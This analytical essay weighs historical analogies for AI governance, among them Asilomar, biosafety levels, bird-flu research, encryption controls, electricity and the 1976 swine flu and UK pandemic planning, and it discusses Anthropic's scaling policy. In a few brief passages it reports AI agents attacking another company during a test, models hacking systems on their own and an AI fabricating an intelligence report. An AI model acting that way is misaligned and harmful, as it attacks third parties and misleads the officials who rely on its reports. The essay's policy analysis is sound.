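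A disaster may make people listen to bold proposals for AI agreements, but both sides would still need a reason to sign. Supporters of such agreements sometimes argue that Hiroshima made the postwar proposals possible, so an agreement on AI may also have to wait for a disaster. Zaidi and Dafoe do find that between 1944 and 1951 serious people discussed ideas that would normally have seemed naive. But the physicist Niels Bohr was urging international control on Roosevelt and Churchill before the bomb existed, and Röhrlich considers it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The most ambitious plan failed even after two cities had been destroyed.

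### How far Hatz answers the critics

Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful without close similarity. This answers critics such as Klyman and Piliero when the comparison is used for concepts or bold ideas, though neither use shows that a policy will work. The term "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" describes a possible conflict more clearly than a new phrase would, even if the plan behind it is weak. The Baruch Plan shows that governments once discussed giving a powerful technology to an international authority, so nobody can dismiss a similar proposal for AI as something no serious government would consider.

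Warnings depend more on similarity than Hatz suggests. Inferring from the Baruch Plan that an unequal AI agreement will fail requires assuming that China would object for the same reason the Soviet Union did, and Hesse and Bartha would want to know whether that similarity holds. Hatz also counts finding out why a nuclear policy would *not* suit AI as a lesson. That requires looking for differences, which is much the same work the critics did, though she calls it a use of the comparison and they call it a reason to be wary of it.

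She also left out works that made no recommendation, so a researcher who studied the history and found nothing worth recommending would not appear among the 43. The review shows that scholars have found many uses for the comparison, but it can't show how often it led them to good advice, or whether they would have done better with another source case.

The critics' objections apply fully to the many works that recommend copying inspections, limits on chips or the bargain in which countries accept controls in exchange for access to the technology. But Klyman and Piliero, who accept limits on chips, do not oppose the comparison itself. Their disagreement with Hatz is about particular policies and is smaller than either side makes it sound.

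## Test the comparisons with genetic engineering, encryption and electricity

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and have owned them since. Genetic engineering, commercial encryption and electric power came mostly from scientists and companies, as AI does, so they are better evidence than nuclear weapons of what happens when a state wants to control a technology it doesn't own.

### The Asilomar conference

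In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a bacterium carrying the new DNA could escape from a laboratory and cause cancer, and many leading scientists stopped their experiments. A committee then asked researchers worldwide to hold off on certain work until they understood the hazards. In 1975 about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume the research under restrictions that then became part of US guidelines.

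In the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) counts this as a success because researchers kept to the moratorium and then worked under rules they had helped to write. The evidence that everyone complied comes from Paul Berg, a biochemist who had helped organize the conference, so it may slightly overstate compliance.

People who want to pause AI draw the lesson that developers of a risky technology can stop voluntarily until they agree on safety rules. The Future of Life Institute asked for such a pause in a 2023 letter, but Vermeer notes that even many of its signers ignored it. He thinks the first moratorium held because a fairly small group of researchers had only a narrow technical question to settle and agreed that the danger was real, whereas AI researchers disagree about the risks.

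The later history of genetics supports this explanation. After the invention of CRISPR, a more precise tool for editing genes, scientists publicly asked one another not to make heritable changes to human embryos. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genes. He had broken Chinese regulations and went to prison, but other researchers had known about his work and hadn't stopped him. When scientists called for a global moratorium the next year, many of their leading colleagues said it wouldn't help. AI looks much more like genetics in 2018 than genetics in 1975. By 2018 the field had far more people and money, and its researchers disagreed about ethics as well as safety.

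Commercial competition is probably the most important difference. A biologist who waited a year in 1974 risked being second to publish, whereas an AI company that waits may lose the customers who pay for its computing. Companies can still choose to wait. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive wrote on November 30, 2026, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. But a company can stop releasing models and keep training them, and one company's decision falls far short of an agreement across a whole field.

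Asilomar is also weak evidence about how governments behave. Five Soviet scientists attended and joined the consensus while their government was starting a secret program to develop biological weapons with the new techniques. Vermeer sets weapons aside and classifies the genetic engineering of 1975 as not dual-use, which leaves out the military use that would worry a defense ministry most. The moratorium dealt with accidents in civilian laboratories, and an AI agreement modeled on it might be limited to civilian accidents too.

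### Biosafety levels and AI Safety Levels

The guidelines that followed Asilomar required stricter containment for riskier experiments, and laboratories around the world now use a similar scale of four biosafety levels. A student can handle a harmless strain of *E. coli* on an open bench at level 1, while researchers who study Ebola work at level 4, often in sealed suits with their own air supply. The scale works because researchers normally know which microbe they have before they start work, and experts have already judged how dangerous it is.

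In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy with "AI Safety Levels", modeled loosely on the biosafety scale. Each level required the company to apply stricter safeguards if a model showed certain dangerous abilities. The comparison is weak in that an AI developer often has to create a hazard before it can find out what the hazard is. Anthropic knew this, and likened AI development to a car industry in which any new car model might unexpectedly develop a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost.

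The lower levels worked fairly well. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reports that the company put its level 3 safeguards in place in May 2025, mainly to stop people with modest resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. The company says it built better filters for dangerous requests and answers because it had to meet the standard. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks, which have also influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

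Anthropic never fully worked out the higher levels. Its models eventually passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish. Microbiologists rarely have this problem, because a stored strain of anthrax stays about as dangerous from one year to the next.

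AI abilities also did not line up in steps. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before its models reached that level, because dangerous abilities don't naturally come in groups, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A model may be expert in biology and still be poor at deceiving its developers.

In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy. The company still uses the level names for safeguards already in place, but no longer uses them to say what future models will need, because it found a fixed list of controls too rigid. It now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is under control. It also separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the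 company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if its competitors all have strong safeguards and it falls short of them.

GovAI thinks it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow in practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Both can be right, but Mowshowitz's point matters more to anyone who wants to turn the scheme into law, since a laboratory that handles Ebola can't relax its containment just because a rival has. A company can still make progress on nonbinding goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company was almost three months early in finishing an automated system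 for finding ways around its safeguards, though the company graded this goal itself.

One threshold in the new policy concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, for example by fitting two years of progress into one. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic changed its statement that it "may imminently meet" this threshold to "has met", according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). At this threshold, the company plans to keep records of all critical development work and have an outsider review its risk reports. Crossing it doesn't automatically require the company to stop anything, although the pause on general releases followed within weeks.

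### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Biosafety rules mostly cover how to handle a dangerous microbe, not whether anyone should create one. In 2011 two teams, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared an accident, or that someone else would copy the work. A US advisory board asked the teams to leave out key details but dropped the request after they revised their papers, and both papers appeared in 2012. The US government withheld new funding from certain experiments of this kind from 2014 to 2017, then began reviewing them case by case. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension until officials had written a new policy.

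This research resembles AI development more closely than a natural outbreak does, because identifiable people choose to create the hazard, as they do with a frontier model. They expect real benefits from it, and they work in places that an inspector could visit. A government can therefore act before the hazard exists, by reviewing a proposed project or limiting who may hold the result. The argument over publishing the flu papers also closely resembled the one over releasing model weights, since nobody can take back either once they are public.

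The comparison is weaker on how to stop a project. The US government paid for much of the virus research and could halt it by withholding grants, but it doesn't pay for frontier models, so a compulsory review of AI projects would probably need a law. AI projects would also be harder to review. The flu researchers set out to make a virus spread through the air and could tell a committee so, while an AI developer trains a model to be generally capable and may discover the dangerous abilities later. Mistakenly refusing an AI project would also do more harm, because millions of people may want to use a new model, while few notice when a flu experiment doesn't go ahead.

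### Encryption

Until the 1970s almost nobody outside government needed encryption. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first meeting to exchange a key, and businesses began to want it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to get another agency to stop funding the research. It also warned an engineering society that a conference on the subject would break arms export law. After Congress held hearings, the NSA began consulting universities in 1979, and they agreed on a limited security review. Vermeer gives this agreement much of the credit for the policy's early success.

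Over the next two decades the government classified encryption products as munitions and restricted exports of strong ones. For much of the 1990s, the only products companies could easily export had keys of about 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values, and a thousand computers each testing a million keys a second could try them all in under 20 minutes. The same computers would need about 10²² years to try every possible 128-bit key.

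The government dropped most of the controls for several reasons. Online banking and shopping needed strong encryption, and American companies lost sales to foreign ones that could offer it. The people the NSA most wanted to monitor could get strong encryption anyway. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, concluded that wider use would do more good than harm. Court rulings on free speech also made the controls harder to enforce, and most were gone within a few years. The controls did some lasting damage, because many products kept a weak "export-grade" option that attackers could exploit. Researchers were still finding security flaws connected with it in 2015 and 2023.

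People who oppose limits on open models expect this to happen again. Vermeer warns policymakers about rules that rely heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall that the government opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software.

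Part of this lesson applies to weights that are already public, and an American rule wouldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing its own model. But an encryption program can be short enough to print on a T-shirt, as protesters did, and a competent programmer who understood the method could write another. Someone who understands how a frontier model works still doesn't have its weights, which take a great deal of computing to produce. Only a few developers can publish a frontier model, so a government could deal with them beforehand. The encryption controls are good evidence that governments can't recall software once it has spread, but much weaker evidence about decisions made before publication.

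The larger difference is in who benefits. Encryption mainly protects its users. When more people had it, thieves found it harder to steal card numbers, and the main drawback was that police and spies could overhear less. The National Research Council weighed that benefit against that drawback, and the balance may be different for AI. Models that find software flaws help both attackers and defenders, while a model that could guide someone through making a biological virus might help attackers much more.

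The free speech argument may not apply to model weights either. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People can't read a model's weights that way, so a judge could easily decide that the weights are more like a machine than a text.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a much fuller defense of Andrew Ng's slogan about electricity. They use "normal" to mean a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies and that will change the economy over decades. They count important technologies such as electricity and the internet as normal too.

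Their argument depends on separating several stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organizations slowly learn to use them. With electricity, the last stage took longest. Factory owners gained little at first by switching to electric power. The large gains came only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Those gains barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station.

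Narayanan and Kapoor find similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used program for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant that somebody already suspected an infection. Failures like this make hospitals cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but this use made up at most 3.5% of all working hours. The survey is old by the standards of AI, but trying a tool is still different from reorganizing work around it.

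They conclude from this that governments should mostly build resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, and avoid drastic restrictions. People also draw this kind of advice from the early internet. The US government paid for much of its development, privatized the main network in 1995 and left the technical standards to private bodies. Vermeer considers this close to a best case but points out that the early internet posed no obvious threat to human safety, whereas people have worried about AI from the start.

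Brianna Rosen, who directs a technology policy program at Oxford, objects to all these comparisons. In Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*, she calls past revolutions poor guides to the speed and scale of AI, and the article warns that they give a false sense of security. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect the economic effects to be slow even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because hospitals and factories will still need time to adapt.

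Rosen's point about control is harder for them to answer. She says experts disagree about whether anyone can make AI agents reliably follow human intentions, and she cites cases of AI models hacking systems on their own. An electric motor could injure a worker, but it couldn't attack another company on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most risks to come from the use of AI products, not their development, but the OpenAI agents that attacked another company in July did so during a test.

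Another of her examples fits the "normal" view better than she may have intended. She says an AI system made up an intelligence report about nuclear material, and the United States nearly boarded a ship because of it before officials found the error. If that is accurate, people trusted a faulty tool in a dangerous setting. Many ordinary industrial accidents begin that way, and better checking would help.

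The electricity comparison also covers less than its supporters sometimes suggest. In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to adopt AI. Their case for resilience against misuse therefore relies on computer security instead of electricity. Automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and although anyone could download them, defenders made good use of them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that things went badly for a while when computer viruses and worms first arrived, and 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. A reader could accept the electricity comparison for jobs and still reject the computer security comparison for attacks.

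*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the LessWrong forum, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor can't conclude that AI is normal from the claim that its effects arrive gradually. That is a fair criticism of the label, though the reply grants that their policy advice may be right for other reasons. The label also doesn't settle how much to regulate. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ali agrees that AI is normal and recommends treating its suppliers like railroads. When railroads controlled most coal transport, lawmakers regulated their prices, and Ali wants similar duties for the few large companies that rent out computing power.

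Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes tests for whether AI has left the familiar pattern. One sign would be AI systems materially improving their own training without human oversight. Another would be labor markets, schools and laws being overwhelmed within months rather than adapting within years. Anthropic's report that AI research has sped up past the company's own threshold is some evidence on the first test, though it doesn't show that humans have stopped overseeing the work. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably put more weight on the second.

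### Vermeer's match between cases and properties

Vermeer compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering on a few properties, rather than asking which one AI resembles as a whole. These properties include how dangerous the technologies are, how much it costs to compete in developing them, and whether they depend on physical things that a government can control. He then describes three ways AI could turn out and matches each to one of these technologies.

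| What AI turns out to be like | Closest case | What Vermeer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Very dangerous, expensive to build, dependent on equipment that governments can monitor | Nuclear technology | Possibly an international agency that also shares the benefits |
| Little danger to safety or national security | The internet | Public money for neglected research; standards set by private bodies |
| Dangerous but easy to build | Genetic engineering, with encryption as a warning | Norms that researchers work out through trusted institutions |

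The approach is useful because it turns an argument about history into questions about AI that people can investigate. It also allows different kinds of AI to have different rules, since a system that recommends films and one that designs proteins don't need the same regulator.

A model can move to a different row as the compute needed to match it falls, which would leave an agency designed for the first row guarding something that is easy to make. Frontier models already belong partly in the last row because they are expensive to train but cheap to copy.

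The advice in the last row also fits poorly with Vermeer's own comparison. He lists genetic engineering as having physical assets that governments can control, and encryption as having none. If dangerous AI needed only ordinary computers, it would resemble encryption in this respect. The biologists who agreed on norms at Asilomar worked in laboratories with cultures and equipment that others could inspect, but AI developers who agreed on similar norms could do little about an outsider with a few graphics cards who didn't know the norms existed. Vermeer acknowledges that agreement may be impossible for some kinds of AI, but the lack of anything to inspect seems at least as serious a problem.

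### When two sound comparisons recommend opposite policies

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a capable new model. The encryption case suggests allowing it, because wide access helped defenders and the controls weakened everyone's software. The bird flu case suggests a review first, and perhaps a refusal, because one misuse could do enormous harm and few people need the details to protect themselves. Both comparisons are reasonable, since both involve information that nobody can take back, and the reasoning behind each lesson could also hold for AI.

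The choice depends partly on whether access helps defenders or attackers more. When a model finds a flaw in a web browser, the developer can send a fix to millions of computers within days. Hospitals and power companies are slower to install fixes, as Kapoor and Narayanan admit, so the answer varies even within computer security. Developing a vaccine takes months at best, which makes a model that helps design viruses more like the flu papers.

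The benefit of refusing to publish a model also depends on how much the model adds to what attackers can already do. A biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put obstacles there, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Refusal achieves little if the model supplies only knowledge that a determined attacker could find elsewhere, but much more if it can replace a skilled colleague who notices why an experiment failed. Anthropic ran its laboratory trial to find out how much a model adds, and the ambiguous result is a good reason to run larger and faster trials.

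Finally, a government needs to know how long a refusal would last. Kapoor and Narayanan think the gap between the best models and publicly available ones is a few months at most. Those months are worth very little unless people use them to prepare, for example if hospitals repair their systems or DNA suppliers start screening.

These facts may lead to different answers for different abilities of the same model, but a company can't publish only the part of a model's weights that repairs browsers. Unless it can reliably remove the dangerous knowledge of biology and show that users can't easily restore it, it has to make one decision for both abilities. In that case, the bird flu comparison should count for more.

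## Check how well pandemic preparedness worked for pandemics

The record of pandemic preparedness is less clear than people who want the same for AI usually assume. They take it that preparedness works, and that countries suffered from Covid-19 because they had too little of it. But in 1976 the US government followed its experts' advice and acted within weeks against a pandemic that never came. Britain ranked a pandemic as its most serious civil emergency risk for about fifteen years, but was ill prepared when one arrived.

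### What preparedness consists of

Pandemic preparedness means the measures governments take before an outbreak so that they can detect it, slow it and treat people. According to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, the US surgeon general, L.E. Burney, named three parts in 1960: recognizing the pandemic, making and distributing a vaccine, and working out what research was needed. Even so, American officials mostly waited until someone had found a new virus before planning anything. Preparedness has since come to include more than Burney's three parts.

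| Part | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Deciding what to prepare for, often with a risk register (a government's list of threats ranked by likelihood and impact) |
| Surveillance | Finding an outbreak early and warning other countries |
| Plans | Settling in advance who decides, who pays and who does the work |
| Exercises | Finding the faults in a plan before an outbreak does |
| Stockpiles | Covering the weeks when everyone needs the same masks and drugs |
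| Testing, tracing and isolation | Finding infected people and their contacts, and keeping them away from others |
| Vaccine capacity | Designing, testing and making a vaccine, and getting it into people's arms |

A mistake in the first row leads to mistakes in the others, because officials who expect the wrong disease will buy the wrong drugs and rehearse for the wrong emergency. With closer surveillance, doctors also find more small clusters of new infections that never spread widely, and people who have heard several false alarms may ignore a real one.

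How badly a country suffers in a pandemic also depends on things that no pandemic plan provides, such as a healthy population and spare hospital capacity. In *Module 1 report*, the first from the public inquiry into Britain's handling of Covid-19, Hallett (2024) points out that many Britons already had heart disease, diabetes or obesity in 2020, and that hospitals and care services were close to full in normal times.

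### Thirteen sick soldiers

In January 1976, thousands of recruits arrived at Fort Dix, an Army base in New Jersey, and many soon fell ill. The state's chief epidemiologist bet the senior Army doctor that the cause was influenza, and the doctor sent samples to the state laboratory to prove him wrong. The laboratory found influenza viruses. Most belonged to that winter's ordinary strain, but the laboratory couldn't identify a few, which the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) recognized as swine flu. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study written for the next health secretary, describes these events.

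Gaydos, Top and colleagues (2006), in *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*, count one soldier who died with the new virus and 12 others who went to hospital. Investigators estimated from blood tests that it had infected about 230 trainees, though Neustadt and Fineberg say up to 500. The virus disappeared from the base in February, and nobody isolated it anywhere else.

Officials had good reasons to worry. The soldiers had caught the virus from one another, not from pigs, and almost nobody under 50 had antibodies against it. It was related to the 1918 virus, which had killed about half a million Americans, many of them healthy young adults. Experts were already expecting a pandemic. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza specialist, had just written in the *New York Times* that pandemics came every eleven years, citing 1946, 1957 and 1968, although two intervals are very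 little evidence for a cycle.

### How a small chance became a million deaths

The CDC's outside advisers met on March 10. Kilbourne thought a pandemic very likely. Most of the others put the chance between 2% and 20%, but nobody argued about numbers at the meeting, and they told Neustadt and Fineberg their estimates only later. None of them expected a literal repeat of 1918. Doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that had killed many of the victims, and the virus had been mild when people last caught it, in the 1920s.

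Three days later David Sencer, the CDC's director, finished a memo that called widespread swine flu a "strong possibility". The facts he listed at the top included the new virus's relationship to the one that had killed 450,000 Americans. On March 15 he put his case to the health secretary, David Mathews. Later that morning Mathews wrote to the White House budget director that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". He had apparently doubled the 1918 death toll because the population had doubled.

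Mathews presented the figure as if the virus were certain both to spread and to be as deadly as in 1918. If each had a 2% chance, and the two were independent, the chance of both was 1 in 2,500. At 20% each, it was 1 in 25.

The 1976 virus resembled the 1918 virus in its surface proteins. Those proteins explained why young people had no immunity, but they didn't show how many of the infected would die, and no laboratory could test for that in 1976. Thomas Reid's argument about life on other planets had the same fault.

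In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) write that the CDC had deliberately played down the comparison with 1918, and that a member of the secretary's staff brought it up in a note to the White House. Sencer's memo doesn't support this account, since 1918 is the second fact on its list. But Sencer didn't predict a million deaths, and Mathews's note did go much further than the memo.

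Mathews explained that when he asked how likely a pandemic was, an official told him the probability was unknown. He took this to mean it was above zero, which he thought was enough to justify acting. He said no politician could tell voters after a disaster that the government had decided not to try because the chance was only 2% or 5%. If the experts had told him their own estimates, he might at least have asked what a smaller program would look like.

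### The decision that could have waited

In his memo, Sencer asked for a single decision to make the vaccine, plan the campaign and inject the whole population. Only the manufacturing was urgent. Companies grew influenza vaccine in fertilized eggs and had just finished the next season's supply. If they slaughtered their roosters, as they usually did at that point, they couldn't start again for months.

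Russell Alexander wanted to consider storing the vaccine until there was more evidence of spread. Sencer's staff objected that a vaccinated person needs two weeks to become immune, while influenza makes people ill within days, and air travelers could carry it across the country before clinics had opened. Kilbourne still defended immediate vaccination decades later, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. But some skeptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that if swine flu had reappeared, they could have planned a campaign and vaccinated people within two months, though that might have been too slow for a fast-spreading pandemic.

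The government ended up waiting anyway. Sencer had hoped to begin in the summer, but vaccinations didn't start until October 1. By then doctors had been looking for a second outbreak for more than seven months without finding one. President Gerald Ford had told the country in March that everyone should be vaccinated, and his officials had never agreed on what evidence would make them stop. Each time Ford asked, they correctly told him that a pandemic was still possible, which gave him no reason to change course.

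### More than 40 million injections

Much of the delay came from insurers, who wouldn't cover the manufacturers against lawsuits. Congress was slow to help until early August, when a mysterious illness killed men who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Laboratory tests ruled out influenza within days, but Congress still passed the liability law the following week.

The program then vaccinated people faster than any previous American influenza campaign. Neustadt and Fineberg count more than 40 million civilians by mid-December, twice the previous record for a season. Sencer and Millar give 45 million in ten weeks. Either figure is about a fifth of the 213 million people in the original plan. Results also varied widely by place. Some small states vaccinated 80% of their adults, while others vaccinated no more than 10%. Houston vaccinated 10% and San Antonio, also in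 Texas, nearly a third. Neustadt and Fineberg suspected that success depended mostly on local health departments, and feared that federal programs might be "hollow shells".

On October 11 three elderly people with heart conditions died in Pittsburgh shortly after getting their injections at the same clinic. Nine states suspended vaccination. The CDC then explained that 10 to 12 in every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die each day, so a few were bound to die soon after an injection. Officials had known this beforehand but hadn't prepared the public for it, partly because they thought a warning would discourage people from getting vaccinated.

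The vaccine did have one serious side effect, Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis. In November a Minnesota doctor reported a patient with the syndrome. He had heard on a cassette tape for family doctors that influenza vaccine might cause it. A state official, Denton Peterson, phoned the CDC, where a surveillance doctor showed no interest in a single case. Peterson found earlier reports in the medical literature and within a week heard of three more patients. The CDC soon learned of others in Alabama and New Jersey, and surveyed neurologists in eleven states. The government suspended the program on December 16.

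Investigators eventually found 1,098 people who had developed the syndrome between October and January, 532 of whom had recently received the vaccine. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979) puts the added risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations. A 2003 review by the Institute of Medicine reached about the same figure, according to CDC's *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Vaccines*, although Sencer and Millar still considered the cause unclear. At that rate, vaccinating 40 million people would cause almost 400 extra cases. The government's advisers estimated the risk of death at 1 in 2 million, or about 20 deaths among 40 million people.

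Sencer and Millar rightly argue that nobody would have given the vaccine's risk of paralysis much weight if swine flu had been spreading. They also say that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to do too little, and that the program cost only $137 million. Suppose there was a 2% chance of a pandemic that would kill 50,000 Americans. The expected toll would be 1,000 deaths, far more than the vaccine caused, so making the vaccine was a reasonable bet even though a pandemic was unlikely. The argument is weaker for injecting 40 million people after months without a second outbreak, because stored vaccine would have paralyzed nobody and kept most of its value as insurance.

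### Neustadt and Fineberg's diagnosis

Neustadt and Fineberg rejected the popular explanation that Ford was trying to win an election. They named seven features of the decision instead:

1. Specialists had too much confidence in theories based on little evidence.
2. Several people had agendas of their own that the program happened to serve.
3. Health professionals were eager to make their political superiors do the right thing.
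4. Officials committed themselves to more than they had to decide at the time.
5. They handled uncertainty in a way that left no basis for reconsidering.
6. Nobody questioned the scientific logic, or the practical difficulties, hard enough.
7. Officials gave too little thought to the press and to the long-term credibility of their institutions.

The agendas weren't sinister. One adviser, the dean of a school of public health, saw an opportunity to "strike a blow for epidemiology", a field he thought undervalued. But people who have waited years for the country to take their subject seriously will find it hard to notice that the evidence for a particular threat is thin. People who have spent years warning about AI could have the same difficulty.

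The episode's effect on public trust is less clear. Begley (1977), in *The Failure of the 1976 Swine Influenza Immunization Program*, concluded that it had increased mistrust of vaccination and of other government health programs. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on the general public was small, and possibly positive, because millions had heard of flu shots for the first time. But they admitted that nobody had good information. Officials and journalists certainly remembered it as a fiasco.

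### Britain planned for influenza

British governments paid attention to the risk of pandemics. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, his first briefing described pandemic influenza as the government's highest risk. Officials put the chance at 3% a year, which is about one in four over ten years, and estimated 750,000 deaths in a "reasonable worst case".

Covid-19 had killed over 225,000 people in Britain by June 2023, less than a third of the number in that scenario. Lockdowns and vaccines kept the number down, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the planners had imagined a disaster at least as large as the one that came, but Heather Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, concludes that the country "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

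The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and covered only influenza. It contained too little on preventing a pandemic from taking hold, or on what the countermeasures would do to the economy and to people's lives. Britain had no test-and-trace system that it could expand quickly. Hallett writes that the government practically abandoned the strategy the first time it had to use it. In March 2020, ministers issued a legally enforced stay-at-home order, which had previously been unimaginable.

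Scientists had warned the government about coronaviruses. Jimmy Whitworth, an expert on infectious disease, told the inquiry that before 2020 a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet". Planners had some excuse for overlooking the threat, because most coronaviruses caused nothing worse than a cold. SARS, a deadly new coronavirus, spread to several countries in 2002 and 2003, but it killed 774 people worldwide, and only four people in Britain caught it.

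A plan based on SARS might also have failed. Doctors could find most SARS carriers by looking for sick people, but Covid-19 also spread widely among people without symptoms. Hallett therefore wants planners to consider what makes a disease dangerous, such as how easily it spreads and whether people pass it on before they feel ill, instead of preparing for the one disease they think most likely. She also recommends replacing the single worst-case scenario with a range of scenarios.

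The 3% estimate shows how much the choice of past cases can matter. Officials got it by counting three pandemics in the 20th century. Hallett's own table lists a fourth influenza pandemic, which began in 1977 and killed about 700,000 people worldwide. The table also includes HIV, which has killed more than 40 million people and spreads in a completely different way, but a count of influenza pandemics excludes it.

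### Why nobody corrected the plan

Britain had plenty of institutions that might have noticed the gap, so many that witnesses and lawyers called the inquiry's charts of them "spaghetti diagrams". Hallett found that ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and didn't challenge it enough, while the advisers had little freedom to dissent and were prone to groupthink. Officials had also run emergency exercises since 2003 but hadn't acted enough on what they learned. Hallett recommends that governments publish the findings of every exercise within three months and a plan for acting on them within six.

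Some risk documents made officials feel safer than they were. The Scottish government made its risk assessment by taking the British one and replacing the population figures with Scottish ones. The Welsh government's 2019 register of risks to its own work didn't mention pandemic influenza and used the phrase "disruption event" for every kind of emergency. Its scores suggested that Wales had become better at coping with a pandemic. The Welsh government's top civil servant later conceded that the entries were too general and "probably gave some inappropriate assurance".

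Hallett's evidence is unusually good because the inquiry could compel people to hand over documents and testify, and it collected more than 200 witness statements for this report. But she judged Britain's preparations after a coronavirus pandemic. If influenza had come first, a government that had moved its money to coronaviruses would have faced the same charge of preparing for the wrong disease, and Hallett still calls influenza the biggest predictable threat of this kind. She also agrees with two expert witnesses that nobody could reasonably have expected Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale.

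She writes that a better plan might have spared the country some of the human harm and financial cost, but she doesn't estimate how many lives it would have saved. She left protective equipment, tracing and vaccines to later reports. Researchers have to compare countries to find out whether the better-prepared ones did better.

### The index that ranked America first

In October 2019, about two months before the first known cases of Covid-19, researchers published the Global Health Security Index. It scored countries on how well they prevented outbreaks, detected and reported them, responded to them, treated the sick and followed international rules, and on how vulnerable they were overall to biological threats. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second.

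If the scores measured something that saves lives, countries with higher scores should have had fewer deaths per person. Researchers test this with a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and would be negative if better-prepared countries had fewer deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health* reports a coefficient of 0.31 between the index and deaths up to July 2020, which is weak and has the wrong sign. The coefficient for the Joint External Evaluation, another assessment of countries' readiness, was 0.37. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, which shows that two assessments can agree closely without either predicting deaths.

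Other early studies had similar results. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* reached that conclusion for OECD countries, which are mostly rich. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, the index failed most published tests, and several of those tests found more deaths in countries with higher scores.

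Laboratories and trained epidemiologists are unlikely to have caused deaths, so something else probably explains this result. Rich countries tend to score well and have many old people, who are far more likely to die of Covid-19. Rich countries also test more and keep better records of deaths, whereas a poor country may fail to count most of its own. The virus reached some well-connected countries early, before doctors knew how to treat it.

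Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, avoided part of this problem by studying only major European Union countries and the United Kingdom, which are more alike in population age and record-keeping. He also followed them for longer.

| Deaths per person counted up to | Correlation with the index |
|---|---|
| Early in the pandemic | 0.52 (higher scores, more deaths) |
| End of 2020 | None |
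| July 2021 | −0.55 (higher scores, fewer deaths) |

By July 2021, countries with higher scores had also lost a smaller share of their known patients (correlation −0.74). Studies of the same countries would therefore have reached opposite conclusions depending on whether they ended in mid-2020 or a year later. But Goldschmidt's result is based on fewer than 30 countries, and the higher-scoring countries in Europe are mostly richer, so they could also more easily buy vaccines and pay people to stay at home.

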